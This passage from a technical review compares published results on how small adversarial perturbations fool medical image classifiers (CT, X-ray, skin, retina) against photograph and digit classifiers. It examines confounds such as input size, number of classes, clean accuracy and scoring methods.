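| Chest X-ray, two classes, ResNet-50 | PGD | 94.0 | – | – | 0.5 | – | 0.0 | – | – | Ma and colleagues |
| Skin, ResNet-50 | PGD | 87.6 | – | – | – | – | 0.4 | – | – | Ma and colleagues |

The photograph measurements date from 2021, but they cover both convolutional networks, such as ResNet and Inception, and transformers. The transformers withstand somewhat larger perturbations. ViT-B/16 is also more accurate than ResNet-50 on the unperturbed ImageNet validation set (81.4% against 76.1%), contrary to the trade-off between accuracy and robustness that Su's group found in 2018. At perturbations of 3/255 or 4/255, all four photograph models in the table have at most 0.1% accuracy.

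### Does the contrast survive?

Ma and colleagues measure fragility by ε₉₉, the budget at which more than 99% of attacks succeed. By that measure, most of the gap between medical and ImageNet classifiers disappears. The standard ResNet-50 misclassified about 97.7% of its initially correct images at 0.5/255 and 99.5% at 1/255, so its ε₉₉ falls within the "under 1/255" range that Ma and colleagues gave for medical models. For ViT-B/16 and a ResNet-50 pretrained on a much larger collection of images with hashtags, ε₉₉ lies between 1/255 and 3/255. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* narrows the range for the hashtag-pretrained ResNet-50 to between about 1.3/255 and 2.6/255. These two networks are up to a few times more robust than the standard ResNet-50, but all three fail well below 8/255.

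A difference remains at smaller budgets. At 0.3/255, the photograph ResNet-50 classified 13.7% of its images correctly, and the two-class X-ray model only 0.5%. If Ma and colleagues applied their budget on the scale from −1 to 1, the fair comparison is at 0.15/255, where the photograph model would have classified between 13.7% and 64.2% correctly, which makes the X-ray model look even more fragile. The difference is surprising, given how few classes the X-ray model has. But that model predicted "no finding" for nearly every patient, so the result is weak evidence about medical images in general.

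Under FGSM, the skin model was less fragile than the photograph ResNet-50. At 1/255, it still classified 30.0% of its initially correct images correctly, compared with 11.4% for the photograph model. Even if the skin model faced only half a grey level, the photograph model's figure at 0.5/255 was lower, at 24.1%. The retina and X-ray models were far more fragile than the photograph model under the same attack, at 1.2% and 1.9%. FGSM is a poor guide to the smallest perturbation that fools a model, and the skin figure is based on only 467 images, but the results do not support the claim that every medical model is more fragile than every photograph model.

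PGD at 1/255 cannot rank models whose robust accuracy is near 0%, because that result shows only that nearly every image has a radius of 1/255 or less. A model with a typical radius of 0.05/255 would look almost the same as one with a typical radius of 0.5/255. Ranking them requires measuring accuracy at several smaller budgets, or searching for the smallest successful perturbation on each image. For the photograph ResNet-50, the PGD results put the median radius between 0.1/255 and 0.3/255, although a stronger attack might lower it. Ma and colleagues plotted accuracy from 0.2/255 upwards but gave numerical values below 1/255 only for the X-ray models, so the medians for the retina and skin models remain uncertain.

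The remaining difference hardly matters to an attacker who edits ordinary 8-bit files, because a single grey level is enough to fool most models of either kind. It still matters for the claim that smaller perturbations fool medical models. The photograph and medical figures come from different research groups, which used different attack code, test images and numbers of classes, and any of these could shift a result by a fraction of a grey level. Experiments that attack both kinds of model under one protocol are needed to separate these influences from an effect of the medical images.

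## What happens when medical and natural-image models face the same attack?

*Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (Joel, Umrao and colleagues, 2022) tests three cancer-detection models and two non-medical classifiers with the same attacks. The medical models failed under perturbations at least five times smaller than those needed for the non-medical models. This supports Ma and colleagues' claim more directly than the 8/255 figure they borrowed. But the two groups of models also differed in input size, training data and accuracy, which could account for much of the gap.

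### Three cancer models, a photograph classifier and a digit reader

Joel's group trained one two-class model for each of three kinds of scan. The CT model judged whether lung nodules were malignant, using 2,600 nodules from a public collection. The mammography model did the same for 1,696 breast lesions. The MRI model looked for brain metastases, cancers that have spread to the brain, in 4,000 images from 831 patients at one institution. For comparison, the group also trained one model on CIFAR-10 and one on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits. All five models used VGG16, an older 16-layer design, and started from weights trained on ImageNet.

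The group posted the work in January 2021 as *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Deep Learning Models for Oncologic Images* and by June had revised it as *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Stability of Deep Learning Models*. In the revision, the CT data grew from 1,702 images to 2,600 nodules. The first preprint reported that adversarial training had "limited effectiveness" on medical images, while the second reported a clear improvement. The journal version, from March 2022, replaced "stability" in the title with "robustness".

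The June preprint gives accuracies at four budgets. These are the results for PGD with ten steps of ε/4:

| Accuracy (%) under PGD | Clean | ε = 0.001 (0.26/255) | 0.002 (0.51/255) | 0.004 (1.02/255) | 0.006 (1.53/255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 75.41 | 41.84 | 26.92 | 25.64 | 25.64 |
| Mammography | 76.43 | 45.36 | 27.68 | 23.93 | 23.57 |
| Brain MRI | 93.64 | 61.36 | 24.32 | 6.36 | 6.36 |
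| CIFAR-10 | 86.13 | 85.29 | 81.93 | 71.90 | 59.98 |
| MNIST | 99.13 | 99.06 | 99.05 | 99.01 | 98.92 |

Joel and colleagues concluded that perturbations below 0.004 made the medical models misclassify most images, while CIFAR-10 required more than 0.01 and MNIST more than 0.07. The table shows that 0.004 is a cautious threshold, since the CT and mammography models already misclassified most images at 0.001, and the MRI model began to do so between 0.001 and 0.002. BIM gave similar results to PGD. FGSM was much weaker on the MRI model, which kept 43.03% accuracy at 0.004.

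### Why the attacked accuracies stop falling

The medical accuracies level off well above zero, probably because the attack turns wrong predictions into right ones, and almost certainly not because the models retain some robustness. The MRI percentages fit a test set of 1,320 images, of which the model got 84 wrong before the attack and 84 right at 0.004. The mammography model got 132 of 560 images wrong before the attack and 132 right at 0.006. The CT model got 211 of 858 images wrong before the attack and 220 right under attack.

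This pattern fits an attack that pushes each image away from the model's original prediction, whether or not that prediction was correct. With two classes, such an attack corrects the model's initial errors while making all its other answers wrong. An attack that used the true labels would have left the initial errors alone and driven accuracy to about zero. The MRI model's 6.36% accuracy therefore probably comes entirely from mistakes that the attack corrected.

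*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* quotes the three models' accuracies at a perturbation size of 0.004, on the plateau, where the MRI model looks by far the most fragile. This comparison is misleading because the MRI model has the lowest plateau only because it made the fewest initial errors. At 0.001, where the attack still left many answers unchanged, it was the most robust of the three medical models.

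### What differed besides the subject of the pictures

A fair test of medical images would hold everything else equal. Joel's group matched the attacks and the basic network design, but much else varied:

| Condition | CT, mammography, MRI | CIFAR-10, MNIST | Effect on how fragile the medical models look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input size (pixels) | 224 × 224, 116 × 116, 224 × 224 | 32 × 32 | Probably more fragile |
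| Training images | About 1,700, 1,100, 2,700 | 50,000, 60,000 | Probably more fragile |
| Clean accuracy | 75%, 76%, 94% | 86%, 99% | More fragile |
| Colour | Grey | Colour, grey | Slightly more fragile than CIFAR-10 |
| Number of classes | 2 | 10 | Less fragile |
| Pretraining | ImageNet | ImageNet | Probably small |
| Pixel scale | Ambiguous | Ambiguous | Unclear |

Clean accuracy matters in two ways. First, the CT model falls below 50% after losing only 26 points, while the MNIST model has to lose 49. Second, models tend to make mistakes on images near a decision boundary, and those images are also the easiest to flip to a different prediction. Joel and colleagues tested this by removing the 20% of test images whose predictions changed under the smallest perturbations. Accuracy on the rest rose to 81.31% for CT, 80.13% for mammography and 98.82% for MRI. By these figures, the removed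 images contained about 85% of the MRI model's errors, 40% of the CT model's and a third of the mammography model's. A model that is wrong on a quarter of its images probably has many more near the boundary, so its typical robustness radius would be small even if it classified natural images.

**Input size** gives the attacker 49 times as many values to change at 224 × 224 pixels as at 32 × 32. How much this matters depends on what the network does with the extra pixels. Suppose that someone enlarges a small picture by repeating every pixel 49 times. A linear scorer can split each weight equally among the 49 copies, and the sum of its absolute weights, its score and its radius all stay the same. Suppose instead that the weights keep the same Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of their squares, as the number of inputs n grows. For weights of equal size,

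$$\lVert w \rVert_1 = \sqrt{n}\,\lVert w \rVert_2$$

so the sum of absolute weights grows by √49 = 7, and for a given score the radius shrinks by the same factor. The budget at which most answers are wrong is at least ten times larger for CIFAR-10 than for CT or mammography, and at least five times larger than for MRI. A factor of seven could therefore explain most of the gap. It can't explain everything, because the mammography model, with 116 × 116 inputs, was about as fragile as the CT model.

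Input size also changes the number of weights in the network. The first fully connected layer of VGG16 has about 103 million weights with a 224 × 224 input, but would have about 2 million with a 32 × 32 input and the same upper layers. The whole network would shrink from 122 million weights to about 21 million. Joel and colleagues suggested overparameterization as one reason for the medical models' fragility, but they did not vary network size separately from the images.

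An untargeted attack tends to be easier with ten classes than with two, which makes the greater fragility of the two-class medical models more impressive. The small medical training sets probably contributed to this fragility, since a network trained on few examples is more likely to rely on accidental patterns with small margins, but no experiment in the study isolates this effect.

Colour could make grey scans easier to attack, but it is unlikely to explain much of the gap, because MNIST digits are grey too and that model was very robust. A grey scan presumably enters the network as three identical copies, one for each colour. If the attacker can change each copy separately, the changes can tint the image, which is impossible in a scan stored with one value per pixel. Suppose the weights on the three copies are 0.002, −0.001 and −0.001. They sum to zero, so a grey perturbation has no effect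 on the score, but a tinted one can shift it by 0.004ε.

All the models were pretrained on ImageNet, but the initial learning rate was 0.0002 for the medical models, 0.001 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for MNIST. The medical networks may therefore have stayed closer to their pretrained weights, and the effect of this on robustness is unknown.

Pixel scaling is harder to judge. The group says that it normalised the pixels to unit variance, but it describes attacks on pixel values between 0 and 1. Values in that range have a variance of at most 0.25, so the two descriptions can't refer to the same inputs. If ε is in units of standard deviation, and the standard deviation is a quarter of the brightness range, then ε = 0.004 allows a change of only a quarter of a grey level. Low-contrast scans would also face smaller real changes than high-contrast pictures at the same ε. If ε is on the 0-to-1 scale,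 low contrast instead makes scans easier to attack, because smaller pixel differences separate the classes. For a linear scorer, doubling the contrast of every image without cutting off any values doubles the radius, the smallest change that can alter the classification. Choosing which CT densities to display as black and white can therefore change the measured fragility.

### Handwritten digits are a lenient comparison

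Almost any classifier looks fragile next to one trained on MNIST. MNIST digits are nearly pure white strokes on a nearly pure black background, so a program could erase most small perturbations by rounding every pixel to black or white. Researchers routinely allow much larger perturbations on MNIST. *Ignition Phase* (2025) uses PGD at 32/255 and 64/255 on MNIST, but at 8/255 and 10/255 on CIFAR-10, because simple greyscale images usually tolerate more. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) tests MNIST up to ε = 0.4, but stops at 0.067 for CIFAR-10 and a small set of ImageNet photographs. In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), FGSM reduced accuracy less on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes) than on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

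Joel's group used a similar range in its own adversarial training, with ε = 0.2 for MNIST, 0.02 for CIFAR-10 and 0.002 to 0.004 for the scans. CIFAR-10 photographs are also far more fragile than MNIST digits, so the large gap between MNIST and the scans is weak evidence that medical images are unusually fragile. CIFAR-10 is the more informative control, although its small images are a disadvantage.

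### The same scans against full-size photographs

ImageNet photographs at 224 × 224 pixels are a better match for the CT and MRI inputs. Joel's group did not test ImageNet models, but *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* and Benz and colleagues report ResNet-50 results at nearly the same perturbation budgets.

To be comparable with the natural-image results, the medical accuracies must exclude images that the model misclassified before the attack but classified correctly under it. If A is the reported accuracy under attack and W is the share of images that the model misclassified before the attack, then the model classified at least A − W of all images correctly both times. For CT at ε = 0.001, that is 41.84 − 24.59 = 17.25% of the test set, or 22.9% of the images that the model initially classified correctly. The table gives this minimum for each medical model.

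| Share of initially correct images still correct (%) | ε ≈ 0.26/255 | ε ≈ 0.5/255 |
|---|---|---|
| CT, VGG16 | at least 22.9 | at least 3.1 |
| Mammography, VGG16 | at least 28.5 | at least 5.4 |
| Brain MRI, VGG16 | at least 58.7 | at least 19.2 |
| ImageNet photographs, ResNet-50 | 23.1 | 2.3 |

On these numbers, the CT and mammography models were about as fragile as the photograph model, and the MRI model was clearly less fragile. The contrast that looked large in the comparison with 32 × 32 photographs disappears when the comparison uses full-size ones.

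The comparison is not conclusive. The photograph model faced AutoAttack at the smaller budget and 20-step PGD at the larger one, both at least somewhat stronger than the ten-step PGD used on the scans. It also had a thousand classes, which makes the attack easier. If Joel's budgets are in units of standard deviation, the changes to the scans were smaller than those to the photographs, and the medical models are more fragile than the table suggests. Still, these results do not support the idea that the three medical models are unusually fragile for their input size.

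### Do medical images move a network's features further?

Yao, He and colleagues (2023) compared medical and natural images by how much an attack changed a network's internal features, the numbers its intermediate layers pass on, rather than by how many wrong answers it caused. The experiment, in *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding*, extends their 2020 paper, *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks*. They tested ResNet-50 networks on retinal photographs, chest X-rays, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each layer l, they used ten steps of BIM at 1/256 to push the average feature value, mean(f^l(x)), as far up or down as possible, ignoring the diagnosis. Relative to their original values, the features of the medical images changed more, which Yao and colleagues took as evidence that medical images are more vulnerable.

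Their medical models were more accurate than Joel's CT and mammography models. Before building their attack sets, they discarded the test images that the models got wrong, 7 retinal images and 101 X-rays. Since a fifth of each dataset was held out for testing, this implies accuracies of about 99% and 91% on unperturbed images. The difference they saw is therefore unlikely to be due to poor learning.

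But a large shift in features changes the diagnosis only if it moves them across a decision boundary, and a network with wide margins could give the same diagnosis after a large shift. A relative measure also depends on the size of the original features, so a modest change can produce a large ratio in a layer where they are small. The medical and photograph networks also had different numbers of classes, which can affect the features a network learns.

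Yao and colleagues also proved a result about the number of classes that helps to explain how attacks behave. In a two-class network, take the features z_i that feed the final layer, with weights w_{i0} and w_{i1} to the two class scores. When the attacker tries to turn class 0 into class 1, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_{z_i} J = (1 - p_1)(w_{i0} - w_{i1})$$

where p₁ is the current probability of class 1. The first factor is always positive and the second is fixed, so every step pushes each feature in the same direction. With more classes, only some features have this property. The steps of an attack on a two-class network therefore tend to accumulate, whether the network classifies X-rays or photographs of cats and dogs. The proof concerns an ordinary attack on the class scores, so it doesn't directly explain the feature test, but it is another reason to match the number of classes.

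The group also attacked the diagnoses at 1/256, using methods modified to keep the features looking normal. The modified PGD succeeded on 99.5% of retinal images, 90.9% of X-rays and 100% of three-dimensional brain CT scans. The brain scans had 491,520 input values, compared with 196,608 for the two-dimensional images. This fits the idea that larger inputs help the attacker, but the brain network also had a different design and four classes.

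### Medical images at CIFAR size

Shrinking the medical images removes the difference in resolution. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) trained WideResNets, which have fewer but wider layers, from scratch on 32 × 32 images. The images came from five datasets in MedMNIST, a collection of small, standardised medical pictures. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, the undefended models had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) of essentially zero. The only image any of them still classified correctly was a breast ultrasound.

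Small medical images are therefore still easy to attack, but a budget of 4/255 is too large to show whether they are easier to attack than small photographs. The study has no CIFAR-10 model, and Joel's CIFAR-10 results in the June preprint's table stop at 1.53/255. *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) starts at 1/255, using FGSM and ten-step PGD on seven MedMNIST datasets. However, it averages the results over budgets up to 8/255 and has no model trained on photographs.

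Mouton and colleagues' adversarially trained models kept between 57.45% and 73.85% balanced accuracy at 4/255, compared with 72.60% to 83.68% on clean images. So the images contain enough information for a fairly robust diagnosis, and the undefended models collapse at least partly because of which patterns ordinary training picks out.

### What is left of the gap

Joel's experiment shows that three full-size or medium-size medical models were more fragile than a model of tiny photographs and one of digits, but it can't show that the medical content caused the difference. The non-medical models also had the advantage in input size, training-set size and clean accuracy, and the medical models had a clear advantage only in number of classes. The comparison with ImageNet suggests that input size is the most important of these factors. Yao's feature measurements are the main remaining evidence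 of a difference specific to medical images.

Other comparisons suggest that "medical" may be too broad a category. Yves Le Traon and colleagues at the University of Luxembourg found that the apparent robustness of chest X-ray models depends on the dataset, the architecture and the measure used. Konz and Mazurowski compared eleven datasets and linked vulnerability to how similar the classes look.

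A cleaner experiment would train the same pretrained VGG16 to distinguish two kinds of photograph, using about 1,700 greyscale training images at 224 × 224 pixels. The task would need to be hard enough to keep clean accuracy near 75%, and the photographs would have to come from outside ImageNet, which the network has already trained on. If that model failed at a perturbation of about 0.001, as the CT model did, the scans would not be the cause.

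## Are all medical classifiers equally easy to fool?

Undefended medical classifiers differ widely in how much accuracy they lose at the same perturbation budget. Ma and colleagues saw a sign of this when their skin model withstood FGSM far better than their retina and X-ray models did. In later results, some models lose all their accuracy and others lose only a few points. Weak attacks and lenient scoring explain the smallest losses, but the remaining results still vary considerably.

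### Seven chest X-ray models

The boldest claim that some medical models resist attack comes from *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, University of Luxembourg, 2023). The paper first reviews 16 peer-reviewed papers on attacks against chest X-ray models. All 16 used a single X-ray dataset, nine tested a single network design, and nine treated the diagnosis as a yes-or-no question.

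Their own experiment used seven models that each score 18 possible findings. Six are DenseNet-121 networks, a common design, and differ only in their training data. Five of these were each trained on one public collection (NIH ChestX-ray14, CheXpert, PadChest, MIMIC or RSNA), and the sixth on a mixture of the first three collections. The seventh model is a ResNet-50 trained on the same mixture. The group ran PGD on 5,120 test images per dataset, with budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255 and 1 to 50 steps. The main results are for 25 steps at 1/255.

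A patient can have several findings at once, so these models are multi-label, which means that they give a separate score to each finding. Ordinary accuracy fits this poorly, and Ghamizi and colleagues replaced it with k-accuracy:

$$\mathrm{acc}_k(x) = \frac{|T_k(x) \cap P_k(x)|}{k}$$

T_k(x) is the set of k findings ranked highest in the dataset's labels, and P_k(x) is the set of k findings the model scores highest. If the labels list infiltration, atelectasis and effusion, and the model's top three are infiltration, nodule and effusion, the image's score is 2/3 at k = 3. The k-robust accuracy is this score averaged over attacked images.

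| k-robust accuracy (%) at 1/255 | NIH images, k = 1 | CheXpert, k = 1 | PadChest, k = 1 | NIH, k = 3 | CheXpert, k = 3 | PadChest, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on NIH | 13.8 | 34.4 | 3.3 | 21.4 | 43.0 | 13.9 |
| Trained on CheXpert | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 6.3 | 9.0 | 19.5 |
| Trained on PadChest | 8.3 | 11.8 | 12.1 | 34.9 | 22.7 | 53.6 |
| Trained on MIMIC | 8.2 | 5.7 | 17.5 | 27.9 | 40.8 | 49.3 |
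| Trained on RSNA | 8.1 | 5.4 | 7.2 | 21.2 | 17.0 | 16.4 |
| Mixture, DenseNet-121 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 8.6 | 32.1 | 19.1 | 37.7 |
| Mixture, ResNet-50 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 11.4 | 22.3 | 30.9 | 39.3 |

The scores depend heavily on the test images. The NIH model scores ten times higher on CheXpert images than on PadChest images at k = 1. The ranking also changes with k. On NIH images, the NIH model leads at k = 1 and the PadChest model at k = 3. Neither architecture is reliably better, since DenseNet-121 leads on NIH images and ResNet-50 on PadChest images. Ghamizi and colleagues concluded that some models are "actually resilient against adversarial attacks" and that earlier reports of 100% success for PGD on chest X-rays are far from true.

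### Did those models resist the attack?

The k = 3 score is more lenient than the k = 1 score. For an image with one finding, an attacker can bring the k = 1 score to zero by raising one other finding above the true one, but must raise three to do the same at k = 3. A random ranking of 18 findings would also score higher at k = 3, averaging 3/18 (16.7%) compared with 1/18 (5.6%) at k = 1.

Ties cause a further problem at k = 3. An image with a single labelled finding has no second or third true finding, so the software must fill those places from the 17 absent ones. If it fills them at random, even a model that always ranks the true finding first would average about 41% on such images. If it fills them in a fixed order, a model's score can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the diagnosis.

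The group gives no k-accuracy for unattacked images, so the table doesn't show how much of a low score is due to the attack. The transfer results offer a clue. For each model, the group also tried perturbations computed on the other five DenseNet-121 networks. Transferred attacks normally vary in strength with the surrogate, but here the choice of surrogate made almost no difference:

| k-robust accuracy (%) on NIH images | White-box, k = 1 | Transferred, k = 1 | Risk-based, k = 1 | White-box, k = 3 | Transferred, k = 3 | Risk-based, k = 3 |
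|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 13.8 | 15.7–15.8 | 2.7 | 21.4 | 21.6–21.8 | 12.4 |
| CheXpert | 1.6 | 1.3–1.4 | 0.3 | 6.3 | 6.1–6.4 | 3.3 |
| PadChest | 8.3 | 9.0–10.0 | 0.2 | 34.9 | 34.9–35.4 | 14.6 |
| MIMIC | 8.2 | 8.0–8.5 | 0.1 | 27.9 | 27.0–27.5 | 1.1 |
| RSNA | 8.1 | 7.1–7.3 | 0.0 | 21.2 | 26.1–27.6 | 0.0 |
| Mixture | 4.8 | 2.3–2.5 | 2.5 | 32.1 | 36.1–36.8 | 9.9 |

The transferred perturbations most likely had almost no effect, so these scores are probably close to the models' scores on clean images. If so, the white-box attack hardly changed the scores either, and the CheXpert model's 1.6% is weak evidence about its fragility, because its clean score would be about as low.

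Clean scores can be this low even though every model has an average AUC above 0.79, because AUC compares patients on one finding, whereas k-accuracy compares findings within one patient. A model can rank patients well for every disease and still give everyone a higher raw score for one finding than for the others.

One passage in the paper describes k-robust accuracy as the change from the model's original prediction. If it was measured that way, the clean score would be 100%, and the attacks would have been very effective. But then perturbations of one grey level from five different networks would all have lowered the score by the same amount, to within about a point, and sometimes by more than the white-box attack did, which is hard to believe.

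The PGD results also changed oddly as the budget grew. The k = 3 score fell from 34.56% at 0.5/255 to 13% at 4/255, as expected, but the k = 1 score rose from 3.84% to 8.06%. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, because a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. Ghamizi and colleagues suspected that 25 steps were too few. The attack may also be poorly matched to the score. It raises the total loss over all 18 findings, and it can do that by slightly raising the model's outputs for many absent findings without pushing any of them above the true one.

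A second attack from the same paper supports this. Ghamizi and colleagues reasoned that the worst errors replace a finding with one that rarely accompanies it. Infiltration, for example, often appears with atelectasis but seldom with pneumothorax. They counted how often pairs of findings occur together in the NIH labels, then used PGD to push each image towards the findings least likely to accompany the model's top finding. The risk-based columns above give the lowest score from three versions of this attack with different loss functions.

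Every model falls below 3% at k = 1 and below the chance level of 16.7% at k = 3. Weak attacks overestimate robust accuracy, so the lower figures are the better estimates if both attacks had the same budget, as the group's own comparison implies. The NIH model's 13.8% was therefore mostly due to the first attack being weak.

The NIH and PadChest models showed some resistance to the risk-based attacks, keeping AUCs of 0.74 to 0.78 and 0.69 to 0.81 respectively. However, those attacks aim to raise improbable findings, not to reverse the ranking of patients, which AUC measures. In *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested an attack closer to that aim on another multi-label model. They trained a ResNet-18 on 8,000 images from the NIH collection and attacked it with PGD. Its AUC fell from 71.0% to 23.3% at 1/255 and to 11.7%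 at 8/255, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

Ghamizi and colleagues' warnings about measurement are better supported than their claim of resistance. For example, the RSNA model was the most robust of the six by two of their error measures, but its k-robust accuracy under the risk-based attacks was zero.

### Do more labels make a model harder to fool?

Ghamizi and colleagues say that in Ma's results, vulnerability "seems to decrease with the increased number of labels". In Ma's table, however, the X-ray models mostly became easier to fool as the number of classes rose. Ghamizi and colleagues also argue that testing only two-class models overestimates robustness, which agrees with Ma's table but not with their description of it.

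Dong's group provides a second test. They trained ResNet-18 classifiers on retinal photographs and skin images, once with two classes and once with more, and attacked them with AutoAttack:

| Accuracy (%) of undefended ResNet-18 | Clean | ε = 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina, two classes | 71.3 | 12.8 | 3.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Retina, more classes | 50.0 | 6.7 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
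| Skin, two classes | 64.9 | 36.9 | 22.1 | 8.4 | 1.6 |
| Skin, more classes | 60.0 | 8.5 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Some of the loss in the second and fourth rows reflects lower clean accuracy, so it is fairer to compare the share of initially correct images that are still correct at 1/255. For the retina, this share is 18% with two classes and 13% with more. For skin, it is 57% with two classes and 14% with more. Both skin rows use the same pictures and network design, so the way developers divide the diagnoses can change this share about fourfold.

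Having more classes seems to make a model easier to fool when the attacker has its gradients, but this pattern weakens or reverses when the attacker cannot see the model. Dong's group computed PGD perturbations on a MobileNetV2, a small network built for phones, and transferred them to the ResNet-18 classifiers. At 8/255, accuracy was 21.2% for the two-class skin model and 38.5% for the multi-class one, compared with 10.4% and 18.7% for the retinal models. The group suggests that multi-class boundaries are more complex and differ more between architectures, so a perturbation computed on one network is less likely to fool another.

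### Smaller losses, and how much they prove

Some studies that report mild damage used only transferred attacks. *Generalizability vs. Robustness* (Paschali and colleagues, 2018) tested three networks that sorted 1,300 skin images into ten classes. It attacked each network with perturbations computed on separately trained models. Averaged over three attack methods, accuracy dropped by 7 percentage points for Inception v3, 17 for the deeper Inception v4 and 25 for the compact MobileNet.

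The average obscures large differences between the attacks. FGSM examples cut the three networks' accuracy to about 52%, 43% and 27%. Examples from DeepFool and from a saliency-map attack, which changes only the most influential pixels, left all three between 66% and 78%. DeepFool stops as soon as an image crosses the surrogate's decision boundary, so its perturbations often fall short of another network's boundary. The small effect of two of the three methods is therefore weak evidence that the models are robust.

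The size of the drop also depends on a model's accuracy before the attack. Inception v3 had a clean accuracy of only 71%, compared with 80% to 81% for Inception v4 and MobileNet. Under attack, Inception v3 and Inception v4 averaged nearly the same accuracy, about 64% and 63%, and only MobileNet was clearly worse, at 56%. Paschali's group sensibly concluded that clean accuracy alone is a poor basis for choosing between models. Their figures don't include robustness radii, and a white-box attack would probably have lowered the accuracy of all three models further.

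Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, compared three medical specialties using the same transfer attack. They trained each target model on a small dataset and tested it with perturbations of ε = 0.02 computed on a surrogate model, which was trained on a larger, separate dataset. When both models had the same architecture and were pretrained on ImageNet, the attack reduced average AUC from 0.88 to 0.13 for eye images, from 0.69 to 0.58 for X-rays and from 0.79 to 0.73 for tissue slides.

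When both networks instead started from random weights, the attacks hardly worked in any specialty. The eye model's AUC fell only from 0.61 to 0.60, but a model with an AUC of 0.61 has learned little about eye disease, so an attack has little performance to reduce. Pretraining had raised the clean AUC most for eye images, where attacks also transferred best, and Bortsova and colleagues saw the same link in their larger models. The differences between specialties may therefore partly reflect how much each model relies on features learned from ImageNet, which the attacker's surrogate also uses.

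### Tissue slides, X-rays and the size of the training set

Kovalev and Voynov (2019), in *Influence of Control Parameters and the Size of Biomedical Image Datasets*, ran white-box attacks on Inception v3 classifiers for eight tasks. Four tasks used chest X-rays, for example to tell age groups apart or detect tuberculosis, and four used microscope images of ovarian, thyroid and breast tissue. They chose the two image types as opposites because an X-ray has a fixed anatomical layout, while a tissue image is a colour texture without an overall shape. As the perturbation budget grew, the success rate rose less steeply for tissue images than for X-rays.

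The budgets ran from 0.02 to 0.20, or about 5/255 to 51/255 if the pixel values run from 0 to 1. Those are far above the sizes at which most undefended networks fail under a strong attack, so the differences between tasks may come from the attack. Kovalev and Voynov left out the sign function and multiplied the gradient of the predicted probability by a fixed step size. For a model with two classes, that gradient is

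$$\nabla_x p = p(1-p)\,\nabla_x (z_1 - z_2)$$

where p is the probability of the predicted class and z₁ and z₂ are the two scores. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.24 when the model is 60% sure and about 0.01 when it is 99% sure, so the attack takes steps some 24 times smaller on the more confident prediction. This could explain another of their findings, that success dropped sharply on images with an original confidence above 0.95. Confident predictions may also lie further from the boundary, but this attack cannot separate the two effects.

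On one of the X-ray tasks, detecting a rotated aorta, attack success fell as the budget grew. A search that used its budget well could not produce this result or the rising k = 1 scores. Kovalev and Voynov suggested that a fixed step size might move an image past the wrong class it was moving toward.

They also retrained the breast-tissue model on progressively larger datasets and attacked each version. They expected the attack's success rate to depend on training set size, but their results did not confirm this. This counts a little against the idea that medical models are fragile because medical datasets are small, but the experiment covered only one task and one network, and a weak attack could hide a real trend.

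### Newer tests on large and small images

Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, attacked undefended models for chest X-rays, mammograms and lung ultrasound with 20 steps of PGD. The mammography model stayed above 50% accuracy until ε = 5, which they call "some inherent robustness". They suspect its large images (1024 by 1024 pixels) are harder to attack.

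These budgets make little sense as L∞ budgets on a 0-to-1 pixel scale, where 5 would exceed the whole brightness range. They are probably Euclidean lengths. Spread evenly over n pixel values, a length of ε₂ changes each value by

$$\varepsilon_\infty = \varepsilon_2 / \sqrt{n}$$

For a 1024 by 1024 image, a perturbation of length 5 comes to 1.2 grey levels per pixel with one value per pixel, or 0.7 with three. If this reading is right, the model withstood perturbations of roughly the size at which Benz et al.'s ImageNet ResNet-50 failed on nearly every picture. Large images may look robust under a Euclidean budget because the same length allows a smaller change to each pixel as the image grows. Under an L∞ budget, extra pixels tend to help the attacker.

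The X-ray and ultrasound models are easier to compare with each other because both are ResNet-18 networks that sort lung images of similar size into the same three categories (COVID-19, pneumonia and normal). Martínez-Martínez and colleagues set the budget for adversarial training at the point where each undefended model's accuracy began to fall. That budget was 2 for X-rays and 0.3 for ultrasound, a nearly sevenfold difference.

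*Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* found a similar pattern in very small networks, each with fewer than a million weights and trained on only 50 images per class. On pneumonia X-rays, ZACH-ViT, the paper's compact transformer, scored 0.813 on clean images and an average of 0.231 under PGD attacks of size 1/255 to 8/255. On cross-sectional retinal scans, its score fell from 0.304 to 0.011, so it kept 4% of its clean score, compared with 28% on the X-rays. The comparison is rough because the two tasks use different scoring measures and the retinal model was weak to begin with. The ranking of the four designs tested also changes with the dataset, so no single architecture accounts for the differences.

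### Is "medical images" a useful category?

The results differ most between models that classify the same kind of image. At a perturbation size of 1/255, Ma's two-class skin model kept 0.4% of its initially correct answers under PGD, while Dong's kept about 57% under the stronger AutoAttack. For two-class models of retinal photographs, the figures were 0.0% for Ma's and 18% for Dong's. Both groups had full access to the weights and attacked undefended networks.

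The two skin models also differed in ways unrelated to skin images themselves. Ma's group trained a ResNet-50 on 18,438 images and reached 87.6% clean accuracy, while Dong's group trained a ResNet-18 on about 2,000 images and reached 64.9%. The less accurate model may have responded only weakly to the image, which would make its answers hard to change. The two groups may also have used different pixel scales.

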